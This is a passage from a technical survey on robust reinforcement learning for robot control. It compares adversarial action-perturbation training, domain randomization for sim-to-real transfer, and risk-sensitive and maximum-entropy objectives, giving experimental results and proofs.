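4. After $N$ repetitions of step 3, adjust the adversary once to lower the critic's estimate.

In the PR-MDP version, the critic trains toward

$$r+\gamma\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\mu(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\bar\mu(s'))\bigr],$$

so states where a takeover would be costly get low values. The NR-MDP version evaluates the blended action instead.

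The guarantees do not apply to AR-DDPG because neural networks only approximate the values and policies. Another problem is that the NR-MDP version searches only deterministic policies, although the best policy may be stochastic.

### What the experiments found

The team tuned the method on Hopper with five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, four values of $N$ and three kinds of exploration noise, using five random starts per setting. They tested the agents without an adversary, on robots with masses not seen in training. The PR-MDP version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse outside that range. The NR-MDP version was often competitive, but small changes in the settings could alter its results drastically, with no clear pattern.

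They then used $\alpha=0.1$ on other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. On most of them, both versions beat ordinary DDPG when random actions sometimes replaced the agent's or when the robot's mass changed. Both also usually earned higher returns without these disturbances. The adversary may help agents explore, since the PR-MDP version beat the baseline on Hopper even without exploration noise. However, random actions are a weak test, and the team did not train new adversaries against the finished agents.

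The team also collected experience without the adversary while keeping the robust training updates, to separate the effects of the data and the objective. The NR-MDP version kept most of its advantage, so its gain came mainly from the objective. The PR-MDP version needed both the objective and the adversary's interference during data collection.

On InvertedPendulum, the PR-MDP version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. ARRLC succeeded on a similar task, which suggests that the PR-MDP objective was not itself the cause of the poor result, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

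Giving the adversary more updates than the agent made the PR-MDP version perform worse, which also conflicts with the theory. Strong duality implies that the return should be the same whichever player trains more between the other's updates. Total training stayed the same, so the agent received fewer updates, which may explain the decline. Training may also have settled on a poor solution sooner. Zhang, Hu and Başar's guarantee for linear systems, by contrast, requires the adversary to find its best reply before each update to the agent.

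### A less favorable retest

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, retested both criteria with TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG. They also introduced OA-TD3, which has no adversary network. It adds a second critic with the target

$$r+\gamma\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the next action and a few gradient steps approximate the minimum. The policy maximizes a weighted sum of the ordinary and worst-case critics' estimates. When the two gradients conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of each.

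The table gives the nominal return followed by the return under the strongest attack tested. This attack chooses perturbations using a new worst-case critic trained for each policy. For the PR-MDP and NR-MDP, each number is the better of the two results.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | PR-MDP or NR-MDP | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
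| Walker | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The older criteria had a nominal return 87 percent lower than TD3's on Ant and 85 percent lower on HalfCheetah. They were also less robust than TD3 on both tasks, but they improved the return under attack on Walker and Hopper. The gains in nominal return reported in 2019 may therefore depend on the weaker DDPG baseline, although the developers of a competing method may also have tuned the older criteria less carefully.

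OA-TD3 has the highest average in every comparison, but it still loses 54 to 75 percent of its nominal return under the strongest attack. Training with random action noise provides much of the same protection on Ant, Walker and Hopper. Similarly, the Langevin paper found that a one-player version, which needs less compute, did as well as two-player training when the robot's mass changed.

### Adapting the perturbation during training

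In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) showed why a fixed $\alpha$ is hard to choose. In NR-MDP training, $\alpha=0.2$ clearly lowered the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah under normal physics, while $\alpha=0.01$ preserved it. But the stronger setting, $\alpha=0.2$, usually held up better when the robot's mass changed.

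The A2P method raises $\alpha$ when the distance between the agent's and the adversary's actions is smaller than its recent average, and lowers $\alpha$ when the distance is larger. The blended action differs from the agent's by $\alpha$ times this distance, so the rule tends to even out the size of the disturbance.

A2P was applied to SAC and tested on four MuJoCo tasks, each under 121 combinations of mass and friction. It was more robust overall than both SAC and NR-MDP training with a fixed $\alpha$, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. Its training returns stayed close to SAC's on most tasks. A2P also did better than choosing $\alpha$ at random.

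A separate Hopper test, with attacks on the observations, gives less support to the adaptive rule. The best setting gave past distances a weight of 0.5 in the average and scored 3,043 without attacks and 2,621 with them. A weight of 1 scored 2,972 and 2,566, but it keeps the average at its starting value of zero, so the published rule should keep lowering $\alpha$ until the adversary has no influence. The small difference between the settings suggests that adaptation contributed little in this test.

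### Agents trained from recorded data

*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) found that agents trained offline were more vulnerable to wrongly executed actions than agents that learned by interacting with the environment. Adding perturbed actions to the recorded data did not significantly help.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) attributes the problem to the common offline-training safeguard of keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. If a motor delivers only 70 percent of the commanded torque, the agent has to command 43 percent more to compensate, and the data may contain no such commands.

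They therefore trained agents offline, then removed the safeguard and trained them further in a simulator with faulty motors. Each fault multiplied the motor commands by factors that stayed fixed for a whole episode, changing the commands by up to 30 percent on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 50 percent on Ant. A search algorithm found harmful combinations of factors beforehand. The table gives D4RL scores without faults and then scores under newly generated harmful faults.

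| Task | Offline only | Practice without faults | Practice with random faults | Practice with harmful faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 / 13.7 | 88.5 / 16.7 | 102.5 / 57.4 | 84.3 / 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 / 12.1 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 89.7 / 55.3 |
| Ant | 119.9 / −21.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 | 134.2 / 56.2 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Training with harmful faults protected agents best against them, but on Hopper it lowered the score without faults by 27 points. When the test faults were random, agents trained with random faults did better on all three tasks, so the agents had partly adapted to the kind of fault they trained with.

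Ayabe and colleagues also varied the probability of a fault during training. One schedule raised it steadily, while an adaptive one raised it when the agent's score improved and lowered it when the score fell. After three million steps, the two schedules gave similar scores under harmful faults, but the adaptive one did better without faults on every task. The largest difference was on Hopper, where the adaptive agent scored 97.5 and the other scored 76.5. But the adaptive agent had scored only 75.0 on Hopper after two million steps, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. The method does not cover delayed commands or motors that reach their torque limits, both of which occur on real robots.

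## Randomizing the simulator to survive the move to the real world

Adversarial training searches for disturbances that make the agent fail. Domain randomization instead trains the agent in many versions of the simulator, with physical properties or visual appearance drawn at random. If the versions vary enough, the policy should handle the real world as one more variation.

According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot came in 1995, when researchers added random noise to the sensors and actuators during training. Newer methods mostly randomize the simulator's parameters.

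### How the training works

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the properties that the simulator may have wrong, such as masses, friction, delays, sensor noise or surface textures.
2. Choose a range for each property and a rule for drawing values from it.
3. At the start of each episode, draw new values and run the policy in the resulting simulator.
4. Use all the episodes to train a single policy.

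Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target in a simulator with 95 randomized parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its normal value, and joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times. Most parameters stayed fixed for an episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions varied at every step.

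The ranges play a similar role to an uncertainty set, but training uses the average objective from the first section, which maximizes the average return across the simulators instead of the worst-case return.

### Randomizing appearance

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the method to a camera-based object detector, which is not a reinforcement learning policy, in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained it on simulated images with random lighting, random camera positions and unrealistic textures. Its average error in locating objects was about 1.5 cm on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, even on cluttered tables.

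The training scenes had to be varied. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped significantly when the team used fewer than 1,000 textures. Training without other objects on the table raised the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference.

OpenAI later used the same approach to track a Rubik's cube in a robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report that a vision network trained without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5 degrees in simulation but fell to 7.8 degrees on real images.

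### Why memory matters

Suppose a robot has to push a puck ten times. The puck is either slippery or sticky for the whole episode, with equal probability. A gentle push works only on the slippery puck, and a firm push works only on the sticky one. A policy without memory can average at most five successes. A policy with memory can try one push, see how far the puck slides, and use the right force from then on, for an average of 9.5 successes.

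Peng and colleagues tested this idea with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries memory from one step to the next. During training, the critic also received the true simulator parameters, but the policy had to infer what it needed from experience. The table compares this policy with others on randomized simulators and on the real arm.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
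|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The benefit of randomization is clear even with so few trials, but that of memory is less certain. In the real world, the LSTM policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the policy without memory in 8 of 12. The LSTM policy did just as well, at 91 percent, after the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction.

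The team also trained LSTM policies, each with a different property held fixed in simulation. Real-world success fell to 64 percent with fixed arm masses, 48 percent with fixed puck friction, 29 percent with fixed timing, and 25 percent without sensor noise. For this task, delays and sensor errors therefore seem to have mattered more than mass.

Akkaya and colleagues looked more directly at what such a memory contains. In simulation, their policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds. When they erased its memory partway through the episode, the policy slowed down again and then recovered. This slowdown was smaller than the one at the start, so part of the early difficulty came from the cube's random starting position.

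They also trained a separate network to read the policy's memory and predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. It was right more than 80 percent of the time, although training had not explicitly required the policy to store the cube's size. Predictions of the cube's mass were only 50 to 60 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. The team suggests that mass matters less for this task.

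### A good average can hide a failing simulator

Suppose training uses 20 equally likely simulators with different floors, and the best possible return in each is 1,000. A fast gait earns 1,000 in 19 of them, but on the most slippery floor the robot falls immediately and earns 0. A careful gait earns 900 everywhere. Domain randomization maximizes the average return, so it favors the fast gait, which averages 950 against 900. If the real floor is like the most slippery one, the robot falls every time. Giving the policy memory does not help, because the robot falls before it can learn anything about the floor.

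*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by training on the worst outcomes. In each round, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the runs with the lowest returns (24 runs if the fraction is 10 percent). This approximately maximizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example, the worst 10 percent is two simulators, where the fast gait averages 500 and the careful gait 900.

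Training on only the worst runs from the start was unstable, because the policy also needs to discover what works. The team therefore trained on all runs for 100 rounds, then on only the worst runs for another 100. The table shows results for a simulated hopper tested across a grid of physical parameters. The 10th percentile is the value that one tenth of the results fall below.

| Runs used in training | Average return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
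|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator only | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on the worst 10 percent more than doubled the 10th-percentile return and lowered the average return by only 5 percent. Training on the worst half did not help, and no setting removed the failures in the lowest 5 percent. The hopper also worked across a broad range of torso masses when training varied only other properties, though not as well as when training varied mass too.

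These experiments were all in simulation, and the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. In Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor test, for example, EPOpt was not clearly better than ordinary domain randomization.

### Choosing the ranges

Randomization ranges may leave out the real world if they are too narrow, or include tasks the agent cannot learn if they are too wide. Akkaya and colleagues adjust the ranges according to the agent's performance. Training starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. At intervals, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and measures the policy's performance. It moves that edge outward if the average performance is above an upper threshold, and inward if it is below a lower one.

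This also creates a curriculum. New policies that the team trained with fixed ranges learned more slowly, and those with the widest ranges took longest.

The researchers compared the methods on the real hand by counting how many times in a row each policy could turn a block to a requested orientation, up to 50. Each policy had ten trials.

| Training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
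|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies performed about equally in simulation but very differently on the robot. An older policy with hand-chosen ranges had averaged 18.8 on the real hand, but only 4.0 when the team retested it after changing the hardware and simulator. Hand-chosen ranges may therefore need retuning whenever the equipment changes.

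For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the policy carried them out. Using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the face angles, the best policy completed a sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips in two of ten trials, and at least half of it in six. With cameras alone, it never completed the sequence. The best policy had trained for months, and the team estimates that the project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. After two weeks of training, policies averaged only 3.8 successful steps with automatic ranges and 1.8 with hand-chosen ranges. The best policies had both wider ranges and longer training, so the separate contribution of each is unclear.

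DORAEMON, the method that Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) present in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, widens all the ranges together. It solves

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathcal H(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success})\ge\alpha,$$

where $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution of simulator parameters and $\mathcal H$ is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. For a single uniform range, the entropy is the logarithm of the width, so doubling the range adds about 0.69. DORAEMON estimates the success rate under a wider distribution by reweighting episodes from ordinary training, which avoids extra test runs. It also limits each change to the distribution and retreats when success falls too low.

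The team tested DORAEMON on a robot arm that had to push a box with an unknown center of mass to within 3 cm of a target. They randomized 17 parameters and ran 30 real trials per method. DORAEMON succeeded in 60 percent of trials, an earlier method called LSDR in 47 percent, OpenAI's method of setting the ranges automatically in 27 percent, and training without randomization in 13 percent. DORAEMON succeeded in only four more trials than LSDR.

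Policies trained on the full randomization ranges from the start never succeeded on the real arm. They also succeeded in only 0.02 percent of simulated trials, so they had failed to learn the task. This supports widening the ranges gradually, but it doesn't show that a policy that had learned the task on wide ranges would transfer badly.

DORAEMON still depends on the designer's definition of success. When Tiboni and colleagues lowered the return that counted as success on the hopper task, the method traded return for more variation. They also set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the policy may fail in up to half of the training episodes. The policy often works within the resulting ranges, but it is not guaranteed to work everywhere inside them.

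Real data can show which part of a parameter range matters. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) adapts the distribution of simulator parameters using real-world experience. Rajeswaran and colleagues did something similar, using a second simulator in place of the real world. After each run in the second simulator, their algorithm gave more weight to parameters that could explain the observed motion. The initial distribution was far off, but the method found a good hopping policy after 11 episodes in the second simulator, while ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000.

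### When randomization closes the gap in theory

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) studied how much return a policy trained in randomized simulators can lose compared with the best policy for the real world. They assumed that the real world matches one of the simulators and that training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return across the simulators.

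Their argument starts by bounding how much the policy with the highest average can lose in any one simulator. Suppose some policy loses at most $C$ in each of $M$ simulators, so its losses add up to at most $MC$. The policy with the highest average has the smallest total loss, so its total is also at most $MC$. Since losses cannot be negative, it loses at most $MC$ in the simulator that matches the real world. In the example with 20 floors, the careful gait loses 100 on each, so the bound is 2,000. The fast gait loses 1,000 on the slippery floor, which is within the bound but still a complete failure.

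The second step is to find a policy with a small $C$. A policy with memory can explore, learn which simulator it is in, and then act accordingly. For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, this limits the loss to the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)},$$

where $D$ bounds the average time needed to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, making an episode 100 times longer raises this bound only tenfold, so the bound on the loss per step falls by a factor of ten. If every pair of simulators differs clearly somewhere, the loss grows even more slowly, at most with the cube of $\log H$.

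With continuous ranges, the number of simulators is infinite. The bound then depends on the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world, and it grows as that probability shrinks. If a simulator counts as close only when each of ten independent parameters falls in the correct half of its range, only about one draw in 1,000 will be close. Unnecessarily wide ranges lower this probability and so weaken the guarantee, although the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

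The condition on $D$ excludes irreversible failures, such as a fall from which the robot can't get up. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode. The theory therefore applies best to tasks where early mistakes are harmless, like repeated attempts to push a puck. Finding the best policy with memory can also be intractable, for the reasons given in the section on robust planning.

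### Do robots need randomization?

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, conclude from experiments with a four-legged Laikago robot that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. Policies they trained without it still walked on the real robot. One trotting policy carried an extra 10 kg and tolerated a delay of 16 milliseconds, whereas the robot's actual delay was usually below 4 milliseconds. Even without randomization, the policies could handle larger errors than the simulator was likely to contain.

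Randomization also did not make up for poor designs. Policies trained without information about the body's velocity, or with stiff joint controllers, failed on the real robot with or without randomization. In simulation, training with randomization raised the delay that the policy without velocity information could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but halved the extra mass it could carry, from 18 to 9 kg.

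Even with the good design, randomization made the gait more conservative, lowering the robot's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second both in simulation and on hardware. However, randomizing only the delay raised the delay the robot could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend testing policies in simulation first and randomizing only the properties that cause trouble.

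Their results are consistent with the puck experiments, where no policy trained without randomization succeeded on the real arm. Peng and colleagues had done little to calibrate their simulator, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently given the same commands. Randomization is most useful when the simulator's errors exceed what an ordinary policy can tolerate. Xie and colleagues tested only fairly slow gaits on one robot, and they expect larger differences between simulation and reality for running and jumping.

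### Legged robots in 2026

Many designers still randomize a long list of properties. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), which trains a legged robot to explore mazes, varies gravity, ground contact, action delays, and the robot's body and motor strength. It also delays the terrain measurements by up to 60 milliseconds, shifts the robot's estimated position by up to 20 cm, and pushes the robot. The training therefore covers errors in observations, actions and dynamics.

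Motors remain a common source of transfer problems. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) randomizes foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and the masses of body parts between 0.8 and 1.3 times normal, but its four-legged robot still had significant problems until the researchers added a learned model of the motors. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) skips the motor model for its humanoid and instead varies joint properties by up to 50 percent in either direction. This avoids the need for motor data, but the policy must work across a wide range of motors.

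Real trials can also reveal what a designer forgot to randomize. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk with stiff ankles. This caused no problems in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when its foot landed at an unexpected angle. The researchers added rough terrain to the training, but they still start on flat ground because early variation can spoil the natural style of movement the robot is supposed to learn.

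Other teams also limit the variation or introduce it gradually. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) uses only small changes in mass and friction for a humanoid on varied terrain. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the minimum action delay rises from two to five time steps during training, and the policies then run on a real humanoid without further training. A successful transfer does not by itself show which randomized properties were necessary, so these long lists of properties are weaker evidence of what matters than experiments that remove one property at a time.

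Some conditions are too extreme for any reasonable randomization range to cover. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (November 2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues use randomization only as a starting point for training a two-legged robot. They first train a policy in randomized simulators, along with a neural network that predicts the robot's motion. They then record the real robot under the new conditions, using several versions of the policy so that the data cover more than one way of walking. Finally, they adjust the network to fit these recordings and use it as a simulator to train the policy further.

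The adapted policies were competitive with conventional methods when the robot carried 80 percent of its own weight and when it walked on an oiled surface. With this approach, no single policy has to handle every possible load and floor, but adaptation requires real data from the new conditions, and the robot has to stay upright long enough to collect them.

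## Risk-sensitive and entropy-regularized objectives as hidden robustness

Adversarial training needs an opponent to create disturbances, and domain randomization needs a range of simulators. Some objectives need neither because they are mathematically equal to, or bounded by, a worst case over models. An agent that maximizes such an objective in a single simulator also prepares for certain other simulators, which can be identified mathematically.

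### CVaR as a limit on how much probabilities can grow

EPOpt, described in the previous section, used conditional value at risk (CVaR) to focus on the worst simulators. CVaR can also apply to the random outcomes within one simulator. Suppose the return is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The worst 20 percent of outcomes are then half zeros and half tens, so their average is 5.

Now suppose that an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most five. It raises the probability of a zero from 0.1 to 0.5, and the expected return is again 5. In general, for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes,

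$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_Q\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]\;:\;Q(\omega)\le P(\omega)/\alpha\ \text{for every outcome }\omega\bigr\},$$

where $P$ is the nominal distribution. The adversary does best by giving the worst outcomes their maximum probability until the total reaches 1. This uses up exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$, so the expected return is the average over that fraction. With $\alpha=1$ the adversary can change nothing, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it can make the worst possible outcome certain. However, multiplication cannot make an impossible outcome possible, so CVaR ignores failures that the simulator leaves out, just as a KL set does.

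### One budget for the whole run

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this result to sequential problems. An outcome is now a whole run, whose probability is a product of transition probabilities. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the transition at step $t$ by $\delta_t$, it must keep

$$\delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le 1/\alpha$$

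along every possible run. It can therefore spend its budget on one step or spread it over several, but it can't use the full amount at every step.

For example, suppose a mission has two steps, each with a 10 percent chance of a fault, and earns 10 unless both faults occur. The expected return is 9.9. With $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary can raise the probability of a double fault from 0.01 to 0.05, which lowers the expected return to 9.5. A rectangular adversary with a fivefold limit at each step could raise both fault probabilities to 0.5, which would lower it to 7.5.

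Applying CVaR at each step also gives 7.5. Grand-Clément shows that this nested version is equivalent to an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP, which makes it easy to solve. But the score it gives depends on when the agent learns the outcomes of random events. A mission with a single 1 percent risk of failure has the same distribution of returns as the two-step mission but scores 9.5 instead of 7.5.

Chow and colleagues tested static CVaR planning on a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5 percent chance of going to a random neighboring cell. They planned on the original map and tested on 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50 percent chance of shifting by one cell. The risk-neutral planner failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, while the CVaR planner, with $\alpha=0.11$, failed in 5. The CVaR planner's successful runs had about 4 percent higher cost.

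The equivalence does not fully explain this success. An obstacle in a new cell can cause collisions that were impossible on the original map, and the CVaR adversary cannot produce those. The cautious routes probably helped because staying clear of the old obstacles also left room for the new ones.

### Where dynamic programming breaks down

Chow and colleagues also proposed a dynamic program that adds the current risk level to the state. If the adversary multiplies the probability of reaching $s'$ by $\xi(s')$, the risk level there changes from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\xi(s')$, because the adversary has used part of its budget. This recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy. But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the recursion can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides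 the risk levels.

A small example shows why. A coin toss sends the agent left or right. On the right it gets a reward of 6. On the left it can take 4 for certain, or gamble on 12 or 0 with equal probability. For $\alpha=0.5$, taking the 4 gives a CVaR of 4, while gambling gives 3, because the worst half of the outcomes is then an equal mix of zeros and sixes.

The dynamic program nevertheless reports 4.5, because it lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has shifted the coin's probabilities:

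- If the adversary makes the left side certain, it has no budget left to influence the gamble. The agent gambles and gets 6 on average.
- If the adversary leaves the coin fair and saves its budget for the gamble, the agent takes the 4 and averages 5.
- The adversary does best by raising the probability of the left side to 0.75. Both actions there are then worth 4, so the result is $0.75\times4+0.25\times6=4.5$.

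A real agent must commit to its policy first, so it can get at most 4. The program calculates the same value for both actions, so it may even select the gamble, which gives only 3.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) show that the program's value for a policy is never lower than the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also give a problem in which no single policy based on the running risk level is best for every initial level. They recommend training a separate policy for each initial level of interest.

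A different formula avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_z\Bigl\{z-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(z-R,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

For a fixed target $z$, the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall below $z$. This is an ordinary planning problem if the state includes the reward collected so far. In the example, a target of 6 gives the correct values, 4 for the safe choice and 3 for the gamble. The drawback is that the reward collected so far can take a wide range of values, whereas the risk level always lies between 0 and 1.

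### Exponential utility and the KL penalty

Exponential utility also penalizes bad outcomes, but without a sharp cutoff. It scores a random return $R$ as

$$-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{-\beta R}\bigr],$$

where a larger $\beta>0$ means more aversion to risk. The score approaches the ordinary average as $\beta$ approaches 0, and the worst possible return as $\beta$ grows. It also equals a worst case in which the adversary may choose any distribution $Q$ but pays for its KL divergence from $P$:

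$$-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{-\beta R}\bigr]=\min_Q\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Bigr\}.$$

The proof is short:

1. Let $Z=\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\beta R}]$ and define the distribution $Q^*(\omega)=P(\omega)e^{-\beta R(\omega)}/Z$, which favors low returns.
2. For any $Q$, this definition gives $\log(Q/P)=\log(Q/Q^*)-\beta R-\log Z$.
3. Average both sides under $Q$, divide by $\beta$ and rearrange:

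$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\frac1\beta\log Z+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

4. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q=Q^*$. The minimum is therefore $-\frac1\beta\log Z$.

With $\beta=0.2$ and the return that is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the adversary raises the probability of a zero from 0.1 to 0.45, which lowers the expected return to about 5.5. The penalty for this change adds about 2.0, so the score is about 7.5.

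A KL set caps the adversary's divergence at a level the designer chooses. Under exponential utility, the designer instead sets a penalty of $1/\beta$ per unit of divergence, and the size of the adversary's change depends on the returns.

A related measure, entropic value at risk, fixes the KL budget at $-\log\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.2$, its value for the same return is about 1.4, compared with a CVaR of 5. It is lower because its adversary can make any change the CVaR adversary can, and many others.

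Exponential utility works much better with dynamic programming than CVaR does. The KL divergence between two distributions over runs is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the penalty also splits into steps. Without discounting, the recursion is

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\;-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta(r+V_{t+1}(s'))}\bigr],$$

and the agent doesn't need to track a risk level or its past rewards. The score also depends only on the distribution of the total return, so the two missions with the same 1 percent risk of failure score the same. Grand-Clément notes that, under fairly general assumptions, only this family has both properties, if it includes its two limits, the average and the worst case.

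### Risk-sensitive linear control

For linear systems, the KL penalty leads to the H-infinity game that underlies RARL. Suppose standard normal noise disturbs the system. Shifting the mean of this noise from 0 to $w$ produces a KL divergence of $w^2/2$ from the original distribution. With a penalty coefficient of $2\gamma^2$, the adversary's penalty is $\gamma^2w^2$, which is the disturbance penalty in the H-infinity objective.

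Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use the long-run version of this relationship. If $y_t$ combines the system's deviation with the control effort, the risk-sensitive controller minimizes

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{2\gamma^2}{N}\log\mathbb{E}\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\sum_{t=0}^{N}|y_t|^2\Bigr).$$

The same controller is optimal in the H-infinity game. It also keeps the system stable under any model error that can amplify a signal by a factor of at most $1/\gamma$, which is 0.5 when $\gamma=2$. The designer thus gets a stability guarantee from an objective that includes only random noise.

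A smaller $\gamma$ gives more robustness, but below some minimum no controller has a finite cost. Even when the cost is just the square of one standard normal variable, the exponential makes the average infinite for any $\gamma$ of 1 or less. Zhang and colleagues describe this minimum $\gamma$ as a maximum degree of risk sensitivity. As risk sensitivity goes to zero, the objective becomes that of ordinary linear-quadratic control.

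### Entropy and changes in the reward

Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning, the basis of SAC, pays the agent for acting randomly:

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\tau\,\mathcal H\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how unpredictable the action is, and the temperature $\tau$ sets its weight in the objective. Researchers had long suspected that rewarding entropy makes policies more robust, since an agent that has learned several routes to a goal can still succeed when one is blocked.

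Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved an exact result for changes in the reward. With $\tau=1$, the MaxEnt objective equals the policy's worst expected return over all reward functions of the form

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\log q(a\mid s),$$

where the adversary may choose any action probabilities $q$. The adversary's best choice is $q=\pi$, which adds the least to the rewards of the actions that the policy takes most often. The average addition is then the policy's entropy.

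Suppose one action earns 2 and another earns 1. The best MaxEnt policy picks the better action 73 percent of the time, and the adversary's worst reward function gives a reward of 2.31 for either action. A policy that always picks the better action can only guarantee 2, because the adversary can set $q=1$ for that action and add nothing. Under the original rewards, however, the MaxEnt policy earns only 1.73 on average, compared with 2 for the deterministic policy. When there are finitely many actions, $-\log q$ is never negative, so the adversary can only raise the rewards by differing amounts, and the result does not protect the agent against rewards lower than those it trained on.

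In an experiment on ten problems with five actions each, MaxEnt learning reached the best possible worst-case reward. Fictitious play did so only when it could also observe the rewards of actions it had not taken. The adversary chose from the set the theorem describes, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not show that the set matches realistic errors in reward.

### Entropy and changes in the dynamics

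Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extended the argument to altered transition probabilities $\tilde p$. The adversary's budget $\epsilon$ limits the average, over runs in the training environment, of

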